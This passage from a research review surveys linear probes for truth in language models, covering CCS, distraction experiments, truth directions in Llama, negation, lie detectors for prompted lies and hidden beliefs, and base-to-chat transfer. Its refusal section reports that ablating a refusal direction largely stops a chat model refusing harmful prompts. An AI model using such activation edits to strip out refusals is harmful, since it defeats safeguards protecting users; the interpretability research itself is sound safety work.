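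Overlap between training and test data also complicates the comparison between the pair. UnifiedQA's training data includes BoolQ, which Burns and colleagues regard as the only overlapping test dataset, but it also includes two versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions QNLI reuses. If all ten datasets count equally, a jump from 50% to 100% on one of them adds 5 points to the average. BoolQ alone could therefore explain at most half of the CCS gain and a quarter of the zero-shot gain, but in principle nearly all of the rise in the supervised ceiling.

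T5 may already have been trained on labelled tasks before any finetuning. The pretraining data for the original T5 checkpoints included labelled tasks such as BoolQ and RTE. If Burns and colleagues used one of these checkpoints, they compared a model that had a little labelled training with one that had much more.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests this more directly. The paper studies whether a strong model can learn from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. The researchers used correct labels to train one linear probe on a base model and another on the same model after finetuning it on the weak labels. The second probe was substantially better, reaching 78% accuracy, which closed 60% of the gap between probing the base model and finetuning it on correct labels. Many of the weak labels were wrong, so the model can't just have copied the right answers from them. Finetuning evidently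 made what the model already represented easier to extract with a linear probe.

### Why T0 does not count towards the averages

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its finetuning had covered every test dataset except RTE. T0's own answers were exactly as accurate as the supervised probe, but some of that accuracy may come from memorization, so comparing CCS with those answers would be unfair. Including T0 would shrink the headline result, CCS's average lead over calibrated zero-shot, from 4.0 points to 1.2.

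T0 is still a useful counterexample to the idea that more task finetuning always makes the right answer easier to find. CCS scored only 77.6% on it, almost 13 points below the model's own answers. PCA scored 65.3%, below its 68.3% on plain T5, though this comparison isn't exact because the T0 probe used the decoder and the T5 probe used the encoder. Training one probe on all ten datasets together raised the CCS score to 84.8%, so a good direction existed that CCS usually missed when trained on a single dataset. A model can thus be very good at producing the label while something else dominates the activations that the probe reads.

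### Finetuning and the most prominent feature

What that "something else" might be is the subject of experiments at Google DeepMind by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They began with a proof that the CCS loss has no preference for truth. Take any yes/no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions a company, and write it as 1 or 0. Let the probe give h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. Then

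consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The probe has a perfect loss and answers each question with the value of the property h. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it. Which property training finds depends on the model and the prompt, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts.

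The experiments used three models: T5-11B; FLAN-T5-XXL, which is T5 finetuned to follow instructions on a large collection of tasks; and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter decoder. In the simplest experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On film reviews in Chinchilla, the accuracy of every unsupervised method fell to 50%. PCA and k-means clustering sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points.

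In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer, so the probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes.

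Finetuning changed how easily the probes could be distracted. In T5 and Chinchilla, a single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the probes track it. In FLAN-T5, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have the same effect. The random words also affected the probes less in FLAN-T5, although some CCS probes still detected them.

A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose the difference between the two halves of contrast pair i is roughly

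tᵢ·m + aᵢ·n + noise

where tᵢ is 1 if "positive" is the correct answer and −1 if it isn't, aᵢ records Alice's opinion in the same way, and m and n are perpendicular vectors. PCA follows whichever vector is longer. If m has length 3 and n has length 2, the variances are 9 and 4 and PCA finds the truth. If repetition stretches n to length 4, its variance is 16 and PCA finds Alice. A supervised probe finds m in both cases because its labels are the tᵢ. In these terms, instruction finetuning made m longer relative to n but did not make the method look for m. Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure such lengths, but the pattern fits their results.

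Farquhar and colleagues' last distraction was a subtler one, a prompt describing Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. The probes had to classify a new text before she had answered. In Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while PCA and k-means stayed accurate. In T5, the CCS probes seemed to learn mainly whether a text was about a company, even when the prompt didn't describe Alice's politics. In FLAN-T5, accuracy remained high throughout. But a plot of its activations also showed a grouping by whether the text was about a company, almost as prominent as the grouping by correct answer, and they attributed the good result partly to luck.

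T5 and FLAN-T5 also differed without any distraction. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, every unsupervised method performed at chance in T5. Logistic regression solved the task, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that the information was present but not prominent enough. However, they report its accuracy on the training data, which a linear classifier with many inputs can fit without any real signal. The T5 ceiling of 84.6% in the earlier test is better evidence for the same point because it comes from held-out examples.

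These experiments suggest that finetuning can make the right answer the most prominent feature in a model's activations, and that CCS succeeds as long as no other feature becomes more prominent. FLAN-T5's finetuning probably included film reviews and BoolQ, so the benefit may be smaller on tasks it wasn't finetuned on. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues estimated an over 95% chance that CCS won't directly help to implement alignment strategies, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't.

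### Does a probe add anything once the model answers well?

In the T5 family, the advantage of probing over the model's own answers shrinks as task finetuning increases. The supervised probe beats those answers by 25.8 points in T5 and 9.4 in UnifiedQA, and matches them in T0. CCS beats them by 12.7 points in T5 and 1.7 in UnifiedQA, but trails them by 12.9 in T0. A probe seems to help most when the model hasn't learned to answer the kind of question being tested. UnifiedQA, which learned question answering but few of these particular tasks, falls in between.

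*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probing with finetuning more directly. They trained linear probes on GPT2-XL, an early decoder, and separately finetuned the model on correct question–answer pairs. They tested on BoolQ, SciQ (science questions) and CREAK (factual claims). The last row of the table is calculated from the differences they report.

| GPT2-XL, accuracy in percent | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
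|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model's own answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| Probe on the pretrained model | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| Finetuned model's own answers | 61.2 | 85.7 | 67.5 |

Finetuning beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. The BoolQ result probably means little, because about 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes". Unless Liu and colleagues balanced the dataset, all three methods did about as well as always answering "yes". On the other two datasets, anyone with enough labels to train a probe would have got better answers by finetuning the model.

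The comparison does not include a probe on the finetuned model. It therefore shows that finetuning is the better use of the labels, but it does not rule out that a probe could still help after finetuning.

A probe may add something to a model's outputs, because the two make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of their probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 validation examples. On SciQ with GPT-J, the model's own answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%. Except on CREAK, they found few cases in which the model was confidently wrong while the probe was confidently right. Usually one of the two was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from better-calibrated probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model represents the right answer internally but outputs a different one.

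Newer results on chat models seem at first to conflict with earlier ones. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions and used it as a probe, choosing the candidate answer that scored highest along it. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 35–48% using the model's own probabilities and 45–80% using the probe. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

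Much of this gap may come from how the model's own answers were scored. Each candidate's score was the average probability of its words after the question, and the model did not see the alternatives. This measures how natural an answer sounds as a continuation, and a popular misconception can sound very natural. Chat models usually do much better when they see all the options and pick one. The probe also had 50 labelled examples of the task, while the baseline had none. The TruthfulQA result depended on those examples, since a direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models.

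The advantage disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues let a model write its own answers. They had the model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose among them. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% if a correct answer had been chosen whenever there was one. They attribute the result to the difference in format between the short answers used for calibration and the model's longer replies, which is plausible but untested.

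A fairer test also gives the output-based method labels, then measures how much the activations add to it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for a Qwen and a Llama model, predicting which responses are wrong. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a predictor built from output signals raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The probe alone worked better on this task than on the multiple-choice questions, but it added little because, in Qwen, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's multiple-choice gain was reliably larger than 0.02.

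## How well do probes separate true from false in base decoder models, and does size matter?

A base decoder is trained only to predict the next token, so if a probe can read truth from its activations, that information probably comes from pretraining. In the best-known experiments, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and concluded that a general representation of truth emerges as models get larger. Later work mostly supports this, but some of the high accuracies reflect the wording of the statements. On one test of negation, the 70B model also did much worse than the 13B model.

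### Truth directions in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements that the models very probably understood, so that a probe wouldn't fail just because the model didn't know what was true. Their main datasets cover the countries of cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), the English meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", replaced "larger than" with "smaller than", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they sampled wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a word like "China" wouldn't indicate whether a statement was true. They took three less tidy datasets from earlier work.

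To decide where to probe, they tested which activations affect the model's answer. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the last word of the statement, its full stop, and the very end of the prompt. In the 7B and 13B models, the full stop's activation carried information about the whole statement. In the 70B model it did so for cities but not for translations, so the full stop may not be an equally good place to probe at every size.

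Plots of the activations also changed with model size. For the number comparisons, the 7B model's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Both datasets separated along the same direction only in the 70B model.

Probes also transferred better between datasets in the larger models. When trained on the two kinds of number comparison, every probing method exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models. In the 7B model, the difference of means did worse than logistic regression and CCS, but in the larger models the three were about equal.

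To check that their truth probes weren't just detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated translations (−0.89). Probability alone therefore can't explain truth probes that are accurate on both kinds of dataset.

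### How much the wording gives away

Three years later, Garg calculated wording floors for these datasets by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the statements. On most of them, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, with 46% on cities, 49% on negated translations and 53% on claims about companies. The floor was higher for the translations, at 65% with a wide margin of error, and for a set of miscellaneous common claims, at 62%.

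The number comparisons had much higher floors, 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". Without any information about what the numbers mean, the classifier can learn from the labels that "than fifty" usually makes a "larger than" statement true and "than ninety" usually makes it false. Even perfect accuracy from a probe trained and tested on one of these datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

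Transfer is a better test because wording learned on one topic rarely helps on another. The table compares Garg's floors, obtained by training on the first dataset and testing on the second, with the accuracy of the original difference-of-means probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
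| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for a general truth direction. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help to judge what a Spanish word means, yet the probes cover 94% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The 70B model shows little advantage over the 13B model, but both are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference.

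In the last two rows, the floors are below 50% because the cues reverse. "Than fifty" points to a true statement in one number dataset and to a false one in the other. For cities, the text classifier had memorised pairs such as Paris and France, which make a statement true unless it contains "not".

The 13B probe trained on "larger than" was wrong about 93% of the "smaller than" statements, so it had almost certainly learned something like "the first number is bigger". The 70B probe avoided this reversal but did little better than guessing. On negated cities, however, accuracy fell with size, from 75% in the 13B model to 37% in the 70B model. Probably, the direction that marks true city statements in the 70B model, at the layer Marks and Tegmark used, tends to mark false ones once the statements contain "not". A badly placed threshold is an unlikely explanation, because they centred the activations.

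### Larger models respond to more of the directions

Marks and Tegmark also compared the two larger models using the intervention described earlier, in which they shifted activations along each probe's direction while the model judged Spanish translations. They chose the size of the shift so that it would move the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. In the table, 0 again means no effect and 1 means a full reversal of the model's judgement.

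| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Both number datasets | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both number datasets | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
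| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The choice of method matters a great deal in the 13B model, but in the 70B model, logistic regression and the difference of means have similar effects when trained on true and false statements. Even a direction learned from number comparisons shifts the 70B model's judgement of Spanish words almost completely one way. These results are better evidence for an effect of size than the transfer accuracies, which had little room to rise.

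The last row is puzzling because, in the 13B model, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text classified truth badly but was nearly as good at making false statements look true as one learned from the cities dataset. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are closely linked in the translation dataset. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations, where that link reverses, would be a stricter test.

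### Why negation can reverse a probe

Probes were already known to have trouble with negation when the Llama 2 experiments appeared. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the CCS method of Burns and colleagues. The model was LLaMA 30b, a base decoder from the generation before Llama 2, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The probes failed in very basic ways, for example on statements containing "not".

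They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models had beliefs. One difficulty is that many properties coincide with truth in any practical training set. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, took the negation failure as their starting point. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, not along a single direction. One dimension separates true from false regardless of grammar. Along the other, the order of true and false depends on the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. Their finding can be written as

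activation ≈ average for the topic + t·g + t·n·s

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and s are vectors. True and false affirmative statements then differ by 2(g + s), while true and false negated statements differ by 2(g − s). Suppose that g and s are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + s, and on negated statements it separates true from false by an amount proportional to

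(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If g is longer than s, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if s is longer, it gets the answers backwards. For example, if s is twice as long as g, the cosine similarity between the two truth directions is −0.6. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels s and leaves only g, which explains why adding the negated cities to the training data helped so much with negated translations.

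Marks and Tegmark found all three cases in a single model, Llama 2 13B. In its early layers, cities and negated cities separated in opposite directions. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. A feature such as "these two things are closely associated" would behave like s, because Beijing and China are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". The 37% in the 70B model might therefore come from probing a layer where s was still the longer vector, though nobody seems to have checked this.

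*Truth is Universal* reports in its summary that the two-dimensional structure appeared in models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on it reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. The summary doesn't specify whether these are base or chat versions, so the figures are evidence about decoders in general, not base models specifically.

### Size, generation and general ability

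Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded to the critique differently in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributing the problem to the models instead of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. They used four base Llama models and the chat version of each.

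| Model | Topics on which the base version's probes passed | Topics on which the chat version's probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These results fit the idea that better models represent truth more consistently. Parameter count isn't the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger but older Llama 2 13B. The probes may have failed on LLaMA 30b, despite its fairly large size, because it belonged to the first Llama generation. From Llama 2 13B-Chat upwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. In terms of the formula above, Bao and colleagues claim that s matters less relative to g as models improve, so they saw no need for the two-dimensional classifier of Bürger and colleagues.

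However, a probe passed if its AUROC exceeded 0.5, so a probe only slightly better than guessing counted as a success. Each model was also probed at only one layer, chosen for how well it separated true from false statements. The poor results were also partly due to the probes, because adding negated statements to the training data improved the Llama 2 results without any change to the model.

Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones and trained the probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained model. The signal must therefore come from what the model learned, although the control covers only one topic. Even a random network might preserve enough of the wording to score well on the number comparisons, where the words alone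 almost determine the answer.

In the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also worked to some extent on pairs joined by "and" or "or", and on exam questions and trivia. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. They were moderately useful in practice. When the model generated 20 answers to each trivia question, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. It removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

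The trend with model ability continues in much larger models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the activation probes did much worse on models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs, so probes that detect prompted lies well may not detect other kinds of falsehood as well.

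### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns the quirks of its training data, training it on more varied data should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed how poorly a probe trained on a single dataset can generalize. In Llama 2 7B-Chat, a logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets.

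They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds of task: answering questions from memory, summarising articles and completing sentences. The table shows accuracies averaged over these eight datasets. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads and scored at least three points higher than probes that read the residual stream. Self-assessment means asking the model whether the answer is correct.

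| Model | Type | Self-assessment | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | Chat | 64.8% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B-Chat | Chat | 72.7% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 59.1% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

The base model had the most accurate probe but was the worst at assessing answers when asked, presumably because nobody had trained it to follow such requests. The larger Llama 2 model did better than the smaller one, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did better than the 13-billion-parameter Llama. The models differ in developer and training as well as size, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

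The variety of training data mattered far more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more kinds of task generally raised accuracy. This suggests that the datasets share a truth signal but have different distracting features, which partly cancel out when a probe trains on all the datasets together.

The probes might still have relied on a shortcut, recognising GPT-4's style, because Liu, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write many of the false answers in both the training and the test data. Four of the test datasets (SciQ and the three sentence-completion sets) come with ready-made wrong answers. On these, the Mistral difference-of-means probe averaged 77.3%, against 76.9% on the other four. Style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, but the experiment lacks a baseline based on wording alone, which would settle the matter.

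An accuracy of 77% is also well below the 96% to 99% in the best Llama 2 transfers. The two aren't directly comparable, because a model may not know the answers to some of the harder questions. But the gap suggests that the near-perfect scores depend partly on using short, clean statements about familiar facts.

### Why predicting the next token might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained to imitate text learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than other pages to claim next that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore predict the rest of the page better.

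Their evidence from real text is suggestive but limited. Annotators had labelled 2.1% of event mentions in 2,913 news articles as certainly false. When one mention in an article had this label, the chance that another did was about 4.3%, twice the overall rate. However, this label usually means that the text presents an event as not having happened, as in "the army did not attack", and such a statement can be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not necessarily that false statements do.

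To study the incentive in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial texts of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example would be "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a fraction ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair is correct can only give the second correct attribute its average probability. If it tracks the truth of the first pair, it can be certain in one case and spread its bets in the other. With many possible attributes, this reduces its average loss by

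H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at one bit per text, when half the texts are false. It falls to 0.08 bits when 1% are false, so training still favors tracking truth, but much less strongly.

The researchers then examined how a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, computes this. It first learns to retrieve the correct attribute for each subject. Later it also learns the reverse link, from an attribute to the subject it belongs to. Every subject and attribute has its own vector, and a token that attends to the whole first pair receives a sum of four parts. For "France, Rome" the sum is roughly

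− France + Italy + Paris (as a prediction) − Rome (as a prediction)

For "France, Paris" it is

− France + France + Paris (as a prediction) − Paris (as a prediction) = 0

The parts cancel if the pair is correct and leave a long vector if it isn't. A linear probe cannot yet separate the two cases, because the leftover vector points in a different direction for every false pair. Layer normalisation, the next step, makes them separable by rescaling each activation to a fixed length, say 1. Suppose the activation also contains a constant component of length 1, and each of the four parts has length 1. For a correct pair the parts cancel, so the total length is 1 and the constant component stays at 1. For an incorrect pair, if the parts are perpendicular to each other and to the constant component, the total length is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. Normalisation then shrinks the constant component to 0.45, so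 a linear probe can separate true from false using that component alone.

The same shrinking affects the model's prediction of the second attribute. The model assigns high probability to the memorised attribute after a correct pair, but spreads its probability more evenly after an incorrect one, which is appropriate because the second attribute is then likely to be random.

Training had two phases in a version that learned all its weights from texts that were 99% true. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and a truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The direction took longer to appear when false texts were rarer. It still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false, but never when all the texts were true. Small transformers trained on short English statements from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, went through the same two phases.

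Experiments on real models support the toy model's incentive to encode truth more clearly than its mechanism. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones, the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to the correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the activations towards the average for true statements generally raised that probability again. They also followed the base model Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two phases overlapped in Pythia, and layer normalisation didn't seem to create the truth direction, which built up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but Pythia probably computes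 it differently.

In the artificial texts, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject. A real model that learned truth this way would represent a widespread misconception as true. This is close to the worry that truth probes detect what is commonly believed rather than what is true.

A model might also track how reliable the surrounding text is instead of judging each statement separately, but the evidence is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that wrong answers earlier in the prompt hardly affected how a probe classified the final answer in Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight existing probes they tested failed. Playing a character may change a model's activations much more than a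 few wrong examples do.

### Would masked-token training do the same?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained only next-token models, so we can only infer whether their account extends to encoders. The incentive should be similar. If the second attribute in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome" is hidden, an encoder has to predict it from the same three tokens as a decoder, and knowing whether the first pair is correct helps just as much. An encoder also has more evidence, because it can use later statements to judge earlier ones.

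However, the signal in encoders may be weaker or harder to find. Encoders learn only from the masked tokens, so they may need more text to develop a truth direction. They also need the information at those tokens, not necessarily at the end of the sentence, so a probe on the last token could miss it.

Negation could also be a problem, since it is a well-known weakness of masked models such as BERT, as Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) note in *Language models are not naysayers*. An encoder might develop a direction that mostly tracks whether two things are associated, which would work on "Paris is in France" and fail on "Paris is not in France". Training the four-token model on masked tokens would show whether a truth direction emerges at all, and it would be quick, since the original versions each took at most half an hour to train.

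## Does a probe trained on a base model work on its chat version?

If pretraining produces the truth direction, a probe fitted to a base model may also work on the chat model made from it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly, applying probes from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to the models trained from them. On short factual statements, the base models' probes did about as well on the chat models as the chat models' own probes.

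### Truth probes in Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues compared the Llama base model with a version that had only supervised finetuning and with Meta's Instruct model, which had been through every stage of chat training. They used six sets of true and false statements about cities, Spanish words, inventors, classes of animals, chemical symbols and general science. In each test they computed a difference-of-means direction from five sets and used it to classify the sixth. They took activations from the last token of each statement, at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral.

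The paper's main text implies that the probes, like the interventions described below, used prompts with four worked examples, but according to the appendix, the researchers learned the directions from the statements alone. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test statements | Llama: base probe on base model | Llama: base probe on Instruct | Llama: Instruct's own probe | Mistral: base probe on Instruct | Mistral: Instruct's own probe |
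|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 95.91 | 94.65 | 95.82 | 95.90 |
| Spanish–English | 97.16 | 98.94 | 95.18 | 88.83 | 84.11 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 92.18 | 88.73 | 90.23 | 87.93 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.46 | 98.75 | 98.93 | 99.09 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 95.13 | 96.18 | 84.19 | 79.87 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 80.86 | 82.47 | 76.27 | 76.09 |
| Average | 89.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 87.2 |

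On Llama Instruct, the base probe does better than the native one on three sets and worse on the other three. Its largest loss, on animal classes, is about four of 164 statements, so chance could explain it. The results for the supervised-finetuned Llama are similar, with differences between −0.4 and +2.2 points.

A probe trained on the base model can classify the chat model's activations more accurately than a probe trained on the chat model itself. Both probes have to classify a topic they weren't trained on, and the difference of means doesn't maximise accuracy even on the training topics. The comparison therefore shows that changing models lowers accuracy only slightly more than changing topics already does.

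The most surprising result is on the city statements, where the same probe scores 81% on the base model and 96% on Instruct. Chat training may have pushed true and false city statements further apart along a direction that already existed, or the probe's threshold may suit the Instruct model better. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but Du and colleagues report only accuracy.

They also left out a supervised-finetuned Mistral model because it performed at chance level. This is reasonable for comparing working probes, but it removes the one checkpoint where finetuning may have damaged the signal.

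Du and colleagues report truth-probe results only for transfer from base to chat. Transfer from chat to base may be harder. In a separate experiment, they copied activations between the two models while the models judged statements. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but those from the chat model often failed in the base model. They conclude that chat training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

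### Changing the chat model's answers

When a probe trained on the base model works on the chat model, it shows that the chat model's activations still contain the information along the same direction. To test whether this direction also affects the model's answers, Du and colleagues gave the model four labelled examples, such as "The otter is a mammal. This statement is: TRUE", followed by a new statement to label. Without these examples, a base model might not answer TRUE or FALSE at all, because it has not been trained to follow instructions.

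They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Let P be the average of the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", which runs from −1 to 1. The intervention effect is

for false statements: (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

for true statements: (P before − P after) / (1 + P before)

If P for false statements rises from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. An effect of 1 would mean complete certainty in the wrong answer. This standard is stricter than Marks and Tegmark's, where a score of 1 meant only that the model treated false statements like true ones.

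In Llama Instruct, the effect ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. The two differed by at most 0.04 on any set of statements, and by at most 0.02 in Mistral. In Llama, the base direction was slightly more effective on five of the six sets. This may be due to vector length, since the researchers added each vector at its full size and a longer vector has a larger effect.

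### Refusal does not carry over as well

Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment on refusal, which is a useful contrast because chat training is meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows the share of Llama Instruct's replies that began with a refusal, on 100 prompts of each kind.

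| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct model | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Supervised-finetuned model | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The Instruct model's own direction almost eliminates refusals of harmful prompts, while the base model's direction hardly affects them. The intermediate model's direction has an effect between the two, which suggests that the relevant direction developed over several stages of training.

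The base model wasn't a good source for a refusal direction. It refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing its own direction lowered the rate only to 17%. The direction may therefore have represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests more than the decision to refuse.

The truth and refusal results are also hard to compare because the methods differed. For truth, the researchers used the same statements and the same token in every model. For refusal, they used different conversation formats and chose the most effective token for each model, which was the fourth from the end in the Llama base model and the last in Instruct. These choices could explain some of the difference between the refusal directions.

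Transfer worked better in some models than in others. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 0.85 to 0.13, close to the 0.04 reached by removing the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base model's direction lowered refusals only from 0.98 to 0.87, while removing the chat model's own direction eliminated them.

The most plausible reading is that the chat model inherits features that already helped the base model predict text, and chat training builds new behaviour on top of them. Text contains true and false claims as well as dangerous requests, so representing truth and danger would help a base model predict it. Linking a dangerous request to an assistant's apology would help much less.

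### Recognising harm, and why rotation costs so little

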